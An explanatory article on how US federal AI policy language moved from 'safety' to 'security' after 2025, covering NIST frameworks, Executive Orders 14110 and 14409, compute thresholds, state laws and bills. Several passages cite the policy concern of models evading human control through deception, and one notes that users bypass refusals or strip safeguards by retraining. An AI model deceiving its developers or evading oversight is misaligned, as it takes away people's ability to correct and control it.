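# The shift from "safety" to "security" in United States federal AI risk language since 2025

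## What did the federal government mean by AI safety before 2025?

Since January 2025 the United States government has changed the words it uses for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Under President Joe Biden, federal agencies treated most of those risks as matters of "safety", including chatbots that explain nerve agents, hiring programs that discriminate and medical programs that make up facts. Under President Donald Trump, agencies have moved toward the language of security, which is mainly about hostile people and countries. The change has come through new executive orders, a new name for the government's AI testing institute and an instruction to rewrite a federal risk manual.

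The terms "safety" and "security" overlap. Safety means protection from harm that an AI system causes by any route, including accidents, malfunctions and effects on society. Security is narrower and means protection from an adversary who attacks an AI system or uses one as a weapon.

Suppose a doctor asks a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, to summarize a patient's records. The model invents a test result, and the doctor believes it and prescribes the wrong treatment. This is a failure of safety alone, because nobody attacked the system. If a thief copies the model through the connection that hospital staff use to reach it, security has failed, even though every summary is still correct and no patient is harmed.

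Some cases involve both safety and security. For example, an intruder might add false examples to the model's training data, an attack called data poisoning. If the model then left drug allergies out of its summaries, a patient could be injured. Someone working on security would look for the intruder. Someone working on safety would also ask why nobody noticed the bad summaries, and would ask this even if a programmer's mistake had caused the omissions.

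### NIST and its risk framework

The government's definitions come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate. In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to help organizations manage the risks of AI. NIST then published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for anyone who builds, buys or runs an AI system in any industry.

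NIST divided the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In the hospital's case, Govern means that managers decide who is responsible for the system, how much risk they will tolerate and how staff report problems. This function applies throughout the other three. Map means working out what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt. The managers should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. Measure means testing the system before it goes live and regularly afterwards. Manage means acting on the results. The hospital can reduce, avoid, transfer or accept a risk, and it should keep a way of switching the system off. NIST left the acceptable level of risk to each organization and any applicable law.

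As for what to test, NIST listed seven characteristics of "trustworthy" AI. Such a system is:

- valid and reliable: it does the job it is meant for, and keeps doing it
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent: somebody answers for its results, and the people who deal with it can get information about it
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached a result and what the result means
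- protective of privacy
- fair, which includes keeping harmful bias in check

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, the chapter of the framework that explains the list, treats "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate items and defines each. Under defined conditions, a safe system does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment", wording that NIST took from an international technical standard. NIST advised AI developers to learn from safety work in transportation and health care. It also suggested practical measures such as simulation, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down a system that strays from its intended function.

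A secure system maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorized access and use. NIST listed data poisoning and the theft of models or training data among the common concerns. Resilience is the ability to return to normal after an unexpected adverse event, which need not be an attack, so the two items were never completely separate.

NIST also treated safety and security separately in testing. For safety, it wanted organizations to demonstrate that the remaining risk is within their tolerance and that the system "can fail safely", particularly when someone makes it operate beyond the limits of its knowledge. A shorter item covers security and resilience, which NIST wanted organizations to evaluate and document. Privacy, fairness and environmental impact have separate items. NIST also warned against treating any one characteristic as enough. Its examples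 of undesirable systems included those that are "highly secure but unfair" and those that are secure but inaccurate.

In this framework, "safe" was one of seven entries and concerned physical and material danger. The White House gave the term a much wider meaning later in 2023.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Agencies repeated the aim in its title for the next fifteen months. The order opens with a list of dangers that includes fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weakened competition and threats to national security.

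Biden then set out eight principles. The first is that AI "must be safe and secure", and under it he singled out security risks in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure (systems the country depends on, such as power and water). The other seven cover innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad.

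Executive Order 14110 defined 33 terms, among them "watermarking" and "self-healing network", but neither "safety" nor "security". The nearest thing to a working definition is its entry for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. Under that entry, the same exercise should look for discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior and the potential for misuse.

Some of the order was compulsory. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models" had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the finished models, and the results of their red-team tests. The order used that term for large general models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Until NIST issued guidance on red-team tests, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons, software attacks and a model's ability to copy itself.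 These duties appeared under the heading "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI" but drew their legal force from the Defense Production Act, a national defense law, so Biden's officials apparently saw no need to choose between "safety" and "security".

Under the order, voluntary guidance from NIST could become the basis for requirements. Once NIST had written its red-teaming guidance, companies would have to report the results of tests based on it, so NIST would influence what the most powerful developers tested for. Biden also gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to incorporate the AI RMF, as appropriate, into guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps toward making those guidelines, or suitable parts of them, mandatory.

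Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 ended these instructions, but NIST has other ways to influence how AI risk is described. It coordinates federal work on AI standards, and its roadmap for the framework lists alignment with international standards as the first priority. NIST's decision to adopt or drop a term can therefore affect the wording of documents other than its own.

### The AI Safety Institute

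Two days after Biden signed the order, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for the first international summit on AI safety, her department announced a new body inside NIST, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI). According to its announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would lead the government's work on "AI safety and trust", particularly the evaluation of the most advanced models. Its tasks included working on standards for safety, security and testing, finding ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and providing test environments where researchers could study emerging risks and "known impacts".

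The next day NIST invited companies, universities and other groups to join a consortium that would help the institute develop its methods. NIST (2023) sought expertise in areas including measurement, explainability, economic analysis, teamwork between people and machines, and "socio-technical" methods, which study a technology together with the people around it. The list did not include weapons or hacking, although NIST did not present it as complete. The consortium had about 280 members by October 2024.

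AISI took a while to become a testing body. In May 2024 Raimondo released its strategic vision, which rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists the basic problems AISI set out to solve: the field had no standardized metrics for the most advanced models, its testing methods were underdeveloped, and governments barely coordinated.

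On 29 August 2024 the institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that set out how AISI would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. AISI and the companies would study the models' capabilities and "safety risks" and look for ways to reduce those risks. AISI also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, called safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation", well before "innovation" was added to the institute's name.

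By the order's first anniversary, AISI had completed a test of one new model before its release and asked for public input on AI models for chemistry and biology. A week earlier, the White House had issued a National Security Memorandum that made the institute the center of testing of advanced AI across the government and told it to work with defense and intelligence agencies. The U.S. Department of Commerce describes all of this in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The institute therefore had a substantial security role while "safety" was still in its name.

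### The twelve risks of generative AI

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), released in July 2024, gave the most detailed official list of what could go wrong. Biden had given the agency 270 days to write a companion to the AI RMF covering generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video.

The profile defines twelve risks. In a footnote, NIST suggested that they could be sorted into malfunctions of the model, misuse by people, and effects on society or the wider environment. The last column of the table uses these categories.

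| Risk | What NIST meant by it | Group |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence | Malfunction |
| Dangerous, violent, or hateful content | Threats, incitement, stereotyping, and advice on self-harm or crime | Malfunction |
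| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorized use or exposure of personal data | All three |
| Environmental impacts | Damage to ecosystems from the heavy computing that models need | Society |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike | Malfunction |
| Human-AI configuration | People who rely on a system too much, reject it too readily or become emotionally entangled with it | Misuse |
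| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact, opinion and fiction, including disinformation campaigns | Misuse |
| Information security | Easier hacking with the help of AI, and more ways to attack AI systems themselves | Misuse |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorized copying of protected work, plagiarism, and exposure of trade secrets | Society |
| Obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent | Misuse |
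| Value chain and component integration | Data or software from suppliers that nobody has vetted or can trace | Malfunction |

The risks are listed alphabetically, so CBRN's position at the top doesn't mean NIST ranked it highest. NIST expressed little alarm about that risk in 2024, citing recent studies in which language models gave would-be makers of biological weapons "minimal assistance" beyond what a search engine offers. Those studies tested models that are now more than two years old, and NIST recommended continued monitoring.

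Confabulation is the clearest example of a risk that arises without anyone intending harm. A language model predicts the next word from statistical patterns in its training data, so it can produce text that is likely but false. NIST described such falsehoods as a natural result of how the models work, and gave the example of a false patient summary that misleads a doctor.

Few of the twelve risks are clearly about security. CBRN and information security are, and so are parts of information integrity, since a foreign government can run a disinformation campaign. Even the "misuse" group includes risks that don't require an adversary. NIST placed human-AI configuration in it, which covers cases such as a lonely user growing attached to a chatbot.

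NIST linked each of the twelve risks to characteristics of trustworthy AI. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, it chose "safe" and "explainable and interpretable", but not "secure and resilient". In the AI RMF, security mostly meant protecting the AI system, while the danger a system posed to people came under safety, even when a malicious user caused it. After 2025, officials classified the same danger under security.

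The executive order had mentioned the catastrophic risk of models evading human control through deception, but NIST left it off the list. NIST confined its profile to risks with an existing base of evidence and excluded "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. Federal guidance therefore already favored demonstrated risks before the change of president.

### Chronology, January 2025 to November 2026

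- 20 January 2025: Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 by means of Executive Order 14148, as the notes to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* record.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signed "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", printed in the Federal Register (2025), which ordered an AI action plan and a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order.
- 3 June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focus on "demonstrable risks", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).
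- 23 July 2025: The White House published "America's AI Action Plan", which, in the summary by NIST, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF.
- 29 September 2026: Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", an order whose effects at NASA Dinner (2026) described in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*.
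- 30 September 2026: NIST updated its general web page on AI, which dates from 2017 and now has the title *Super intelligence*.
- 12 October 2026: Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report that three senior officials would leave the center, by then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
- 24 November 2026: CAISSI asked for public comment, through NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on a draft about measuring "uplift", the help that a model gives a person with a harmful task beyond what that person could do alone.

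## What became of the "dual-use foundation model" category?

The compulsory parts of Executive Order 14110 applied mainly to "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is an AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. "Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers and aircraft electronics.

Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 removed the category from federal policy, but the idea behind it, that governments should watch the most capable models more closely, has lasted. California and New York have since put similar categories into law, members of Congress have proposed others, and in June 2026 Trump created one called the "covered frontier model". Whether a model falls into Trump's category depends on a secret test of its hacking ability.

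### The definition

The text of the order in the Federal Register sets out several conditions. A dual-use foundation model:

- is "trained on broad data", such as a large part of the internet
- "generally uses self-supervision", which means that it learns by predicting pieces of its own training data, such as the next word, without people labeling every example
- has "at least tens of billions of parameters", the numbers that training adjusts
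- works "across a wide range of contexts"
- performs very well, or would after an easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety

The conditions on data, size and range fit almost any leading chatbot of the time. The condition on dangerous tasks narrows the category, and it is much the hardest to apply. Biden's officials illustrated it with three dangers:

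1. The model makes it substantially easier for people without expertise to design, make, obtain or use CBRN weapons.
2. The model enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets.
3. The model permits "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

The words "such as by" introduce these as examples, so a model could also qualify by posing some other serious risk. The weapons example concerns "non-experts", so a model that only saved a trained chemist some time wouldn't match it. The example about control doesn't specify who evades it, though the most natural reading is that the model does.

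The category covered both security and safety. It included CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, which involve a hostile person using the model, as well as models deceiving their own developers, which can happen without an adversary.

A model with dangerous abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching them. This makes sense because safeguards can fail. A chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but users sometimes find a way around the refusal, and somebody with a copy of the model can often remove it with a little extra training.

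### The reporting thresholds

A definition based on dangerous abilities has a practical problem. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but the reporting duty began when a company was still planning to train one. Biden therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until then, companies had to use interim thresholds based on computing power, which engineers count in operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic:

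- for most models, more than 10²⁶ operations in training (a 1 followed by 26 zeros)
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10²³ operations, which is a thousand times lower
- for a computing cluster, a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, in a single data center whose machines are connected at more than 100 gigabits per second

Owners of such clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, even if they were not training a model. The order contains no explanation for the lower biological threshold. Its drafters presumably thought that a specialized model could be much smaller than a chatbot and still help somebody design a pathogen.

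A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations for a language model:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is there because training takes roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how to correct the model. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the calculation is:

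6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

That is a little over a third of the threshold, so the developer would have had nothing to report about the model. The developer would have had to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold. A cluster that just met the reporting limit could in theory finish the original training in 100 hours and reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. Real clusters take longer because they never run at full capacity.

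The definition and the thresholds don't match perfectly. The 400-billion-parameter model is easily large enough to meet the definition and might well be able to help a novice build a weapon, but it falls below the reporting threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's paper *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that computing power was the only test for general-purpose models under the interim rule. Conversely, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens of DNA would just exceed the biological threshold but have too few parameters to meet the definition.

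Biden's order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. Until the department chose its own test, a model counted if it exceeded the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and its developer trained it on a cluster above the reporting limit. This part of the order relied on emergency powers against foreign hackers.

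### Is computing power a good test?

Many critics think computing power is a poor guide to danger. It is a proxy for a model's capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations* warns that definitions with several such layers can drift from their purpose. In particular, developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a fixed threshold can miss more and more capable models.

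The policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, adds that a company can arrange its training to stay below the threshold. It can also change a finished model's abilities through later training that uses very little computing. Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, is another way around the threshold. The second model can pick up much of the first one's ability at a fraction of the cost.

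Supporters mostly concede this and defend the threshold on practical grounds. A company can estimate how much computing power it will use before training starts, an official can check the figure, and the hardware is expensive and hard to hide. Parameter counts and the size of the training data can also be measured, but computing power is more closely related to performance and harder to manipulate. Tests of dangerous abilities are more relevant, but they come later and their results can be disputed.

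De Mooy's position is fairly close to this one. She calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk", and wants officials to publish some kind of threshold and combine it with tests of dangerous capabilities. Export-control officials have done something similar for decades. They publish the encryption key lengths and chip speeds that trigger a control but keep their assessment methods classified.

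The strength of the objection depends on what happens when a model exceeds the threshold. Executive Order 14110 required only a report. If the threshold missed a dangerous model, the government lost some information, and the Commerce Department could have adjusted the number. The objection seems much stronger against a law that has no other test and whose threshold only the legislature can lower.

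In May 2024, California's state senate passed a version of SB 1047, an AI safety bill, that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computing in 2024. As algorithms improved, the bill would have covered models trained with less and less computing.

After companies and other critics complained that the bill would hold back innovation, legislators dropped the performance test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. The bill then covered only models that exceeded both the computing and cost thresholds. Since computing tends to get cheaper, the cost threshold would have exempted more models over time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither approach was tried in practice.

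The European Union set a lower threshold. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The training compute of the 400-billion-parameter model would be more than three times the European threshold.

### What the revocation undid

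Revoking an executive order ends the president's instructions to agencies but leaves in place the laws behind them and anything agencies have already published. From 20 January 2025 the definition of a dual-use foundation model had no legal force, and the Secretary of Commerce was no longer under orders to collect reports. The Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to make the reports compulsory, is still in force, so a later president could use it again.

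That left the documents agencies had written while the order was in force. Trump assigned three White House advisers to review them, according to the Federal Register. Four projects had used the category or its threshold, and they ended in different ways.

The first was a permanent reporting rule, proposed in September 2024 by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required companies to report every quarter on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on large computing clusters, including their plans for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent follow-up questions.

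*BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Akin, gives the proposed rule's connection speed threshold for clusters as 300 gigabits per second. That is three times the figure in Biden's order, so the rule would have covered fewer clusters. The summary includes no lower threshold for biological models.

The public comment period ended on 11 October 2024, and Biden's officials did not finish the rule in the about three months they had left. In February 2026 an online tracker still listed the notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security as a proposed rule, which is not binding. *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models*, from another law firm, Steptoe, says the proposal rested mainly on Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act. With the order revoked, the proposal is dead in practice, even if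 nobody has formally withdrawn it.

NIST's guidance on misuse also appears to have remained a draft. Biden had told the agency to help developers assess and manage the risks of dual-use foundation models. The AI Safety Institute responded with NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a voluntary guide to topics such as model theft and testing for dangerous abilities before release. It published one draft in July 2024 and another in January 2025, shortly before Trump took office. The second draft covered biology, chemistry, hacking and openly released models in more detail. Companies can still follow the draft, but the reporting duty that supported it is gone.

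A third document, published in July 2024 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, was a report on dual-use foundation models with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model has learned, and anyone who can download them can run and change the model. The report advised against restricting open weights at that point and recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. The order that commissioned the report has been revoked, but the report still stands as published advice. It needed no further action because it never created any obligations that an agency could cancel.

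The last was an export control, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025. It limited exports of advanced chips country by country and created a control on the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the interim threshold from Biden's Executive Order 14110. Revoking the order didn't affect the rule, because export controls have their own legal basis.

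Trump's officials rescinded the rule separately in May 2025. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, they said it had "stifled American innovation". The rescission also ended the control on weights before companies had to comply.

The federal government was therefore left with no compulsory rule based on the category. Only the export control required a decision to end it. The reporting rule and the NIST guidance were unfinished when Biden left office, and without his order, officials had little reason to finish them.

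### State laws

California legislators took up the idea in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. The law regulates developers of a "frontier model", defined as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

California's law defines the models it covers mainly by the training-compute threshold that Biden's order had used as a placeholder. It sets no minimum number of parameters and doesn't require a model to have dangerous capabilities. A separate definition of "catastrophic risk" covers help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developers' or users' control. A company can therefore tell whether the law applies to it without first deciding whether its model is dangerous.

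California also counts later training toward the total. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the model exceeds the threshold. This answers part of De Mooy's objection, because companies can't avoid the law by splitting a large training run into stages. But it doesn't address small modifications. If somebody uses a little extra training to teach the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example to hack, the model stays far below the threshold.

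New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a slightly different definition. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. It also covered some smaller models distilled from a frontier model, which would have closed a gap in the California approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. By June 2026, a similar bill in Illinois was waiting for the governor's signature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

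These laws kept the word "safety" as well as the threshold. New York's act has the word in its name, and California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents".

Trump has tried to limit state regulation of AI. His December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so the administration needs a court or Congress to override them.

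### Bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to replace the state laws with a similar federal law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It uses California's threshold and counts later training the same way. For three years, it would also override state laws on the development of AI models.

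On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced the frontier-model part as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve one of the following:

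- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, in each case without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

The bill includes all three dangers from Biden's definition. The sponsors added "cyber" to the list of weapons between June and July. They also excluded information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form, so a model doesn't create a catastrophic risk under the bill by repeating a chemistry textbook.

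The heaviest duties would apply to companies rather than to particular models. A "very large" developer, for instance, is one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These financial tests are another way to address the weakness of the computing threshold, which small companies and universities may begin to pass as training gets cheaper and 10²⁶ operations come within their reach. The tests would spare them most of the compliance work, but would also spare a small company with a very dangerous model.

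Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge would have to review the computing threshold at least every two years and consider advances in algorithms and hardware, but could only raise it. Lowering it would take another act of Congress, even though better algorithms are a reason to do so, since they let developers build dangerous models with less computing.

That official would be the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The sponsors chose "security" for the new office but kept "critical safety incident" for the events that companies would report, including theft of a model's weights and loss of control. Like Biden's officials, they use both words for much the same problems.

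Neither bill is law. LegiScan's record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed in early September that the House had referred it to two committees and done nothing more. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

### The covered frontier model

The White House brought back a special category for powerful models on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that scores above a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting other officials. NIST only advises on the design of the process.

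A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and Trump's order rules out using it as authority for compulsory licensing.

| Measure | What brings a model in | Dangers named | Effect on developers |
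|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Dangerous abilities; for reporting, more than 10²⁶ operations or the lower biological threshold | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Compulsory reports |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes without oversight, evasion of control | Compulsory |
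| FRONTIER Act (2026 bill) | Same as California | Same as California, plus cyber weapons | Compulsory, if Congress passes it |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Score on a classified test | Cyberattacks | Voluntary |

Of the three dangers in Biden's definition, only hacking can make a model "covered" under Trump's order. A model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent but was mediocre at finding software flaws would clearly have been a dual-use foundation model, but it wouldn't be a covered frontier model. The same is true of a model that deceived its developers but wasn't especially good at hacking. Trump's order does not stop officials from studying the other two dangers in other ways.

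Trump's approach has an advantage over a computing threshold because it measures an ability directly. The NSA can designate a small, efficient model that is very good at breaking into computers, even though a law based on 10²⁶ operations would miss it.

The disadvantage is that companies can't predict the result. Under Biden's interim rule, a developer could work it out by multiplying three numbers before spending any money on training, but now it has to ask the government. De Mooy argues that officials could keep the technical details secret and still publish which kinds of ability trigger a review, what standard of evidence applies and how the NSA director decides.

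The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Trump's order doesn't define a covered frontier model. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if officials get too little time to find the risks. It sees an "apparent shift in focus" from AI safety to AI security between Biden's order and Trump's, but notes that some of the tasks in the two orders are similar. The government is again trying to examine powerful models early, but it is looking for fewer dangers and can't require developers to take part.

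The White House said in August that it had finished the framework on time. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but that the administration did not plan to publish the final version. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) explained that the public and much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered, where the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described it as a "de facto" licensing system.

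The arrangement may not be entirely voluntary, because the government had already acted against a company without any general category. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a license to export the models or give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* reports that the department withdrew the requirement on 30 June.

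The letter named the two models but gave no definition that would let another company tell whether its own might be next. The letter's legal basis was also uncertain. Export law covers the "release" of a technology to a foreigner, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay casts doubt on whether this includes letting someone type questions into a chatbot, since the user never sees the weights.

Commerce might have had a stronger case if it could have classified the models under an export category for weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have provided one, but the Trump administration had rescinded it thirteen months earlier.

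## How did the AI Safety Institute lose the word "safety"?

The AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, stayed open after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and kept its name for another four and a half months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025. By then Trump had set different aims for AI policy, Vice President JD Vance had told an international summit that worrying about safety was not the way to win at AI, and NIST had reportedly removed the term "safety" from an agreement with its outside researchers.

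### Executive Order 14179

On 23 January 2025, three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its stated policy is to keep and extend American "dominance" in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump wrote that, to keep its lead, the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The word "safe" appears once in the order's two Federal Register pages, in the title of Biden's order.

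Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

The order doesn't mention the AI Safety Institute, but it put the institute at some risk. Three advisers had to look for anything agencies had done under Biden's order that might hinder the new policy, and agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind it where the law allowed. NIST had written in 2024 that it set up the institute "at the direction of President Biden", which made the institute an obvious candidate for this review. But testing powerful models could serve national security, one of the three purposes in Trump's order. Lutnick made roughly the same argument in June.

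### Vance's speech in Paris

Vance spoke on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, on his first foreign trip in office. Britain had hosted the first summit in the series in 2023, under the title of AI safety. Vance mentions that title near the start of his speech and says he has come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead, according to The Spectator's transcript, *Read*.

Vance's best-known line was that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". According to The Washington Times (2025), he added that it would be won by building, and gave power plants and chip factories as examples. The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists four priorities from the speech: make American AI the world's standard, avoid excessive regulation, remove ideological bias, and see that workers benefit. Much of the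 audience was European, and the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treated the warning about regulation as the main news.

Vance did talk about security, and he took the danger from foreign governments seriously. In a passage in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused hostile foreign adversaries of using AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", and of stealing AI to strengthen their armies and spy agencies. He promised that the administration would block such efforts.

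Richards (2025), a policy director at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" after earlier summits that had focused on safety. The AI Safety Institute's staff were not in the audience because they had not been invited (Axios, 2025).

### Job cuts and a reworded agreement

A week later, on 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees, mostly recent hires with weaker job protection, expected to lose their jobs at any moment. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was so new, and Axios wrote that the cuts would leave it "gutted". Fortune (2025) put the planned cuts at up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. It also noted that they contrasted with Lutnick's testimony at his Senate confirmation hearing three weeks earlier, when he praised NIST's work on AI and said the agency had "some of the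 greatest scientists in the world".

The cuts that followed were much smaller than the February reports had suggested. On 3 March NIST fired 73 probationary employees, according to Axios (2025). Of these, 42 worked in the offices that run federal subsidies for chip factories, and none were technical staff. A dismissed employee quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) said that two-thirds of the chip program's staff had gone. The institute's researchers and testers therefore seem to have kept their jobs in this round.

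NIST also changed the skills it expected members of the institute's research consortium to bring. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) recounts a *Wired* report that a new version of the cooperative research agreement members sign with NIST had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from those skills. All three had appeared in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST's notice inviting organizations to join.

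Under the new agreement, members were to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The wording evidently draws on Trump's Executive Order 14179, which lists human flourishing and economic competitiveness as the first two purposes of its policy, but it omits the third, national security. At this point NIST was replacing the language of safety with that of competition and politics, and security became prominent only in June.

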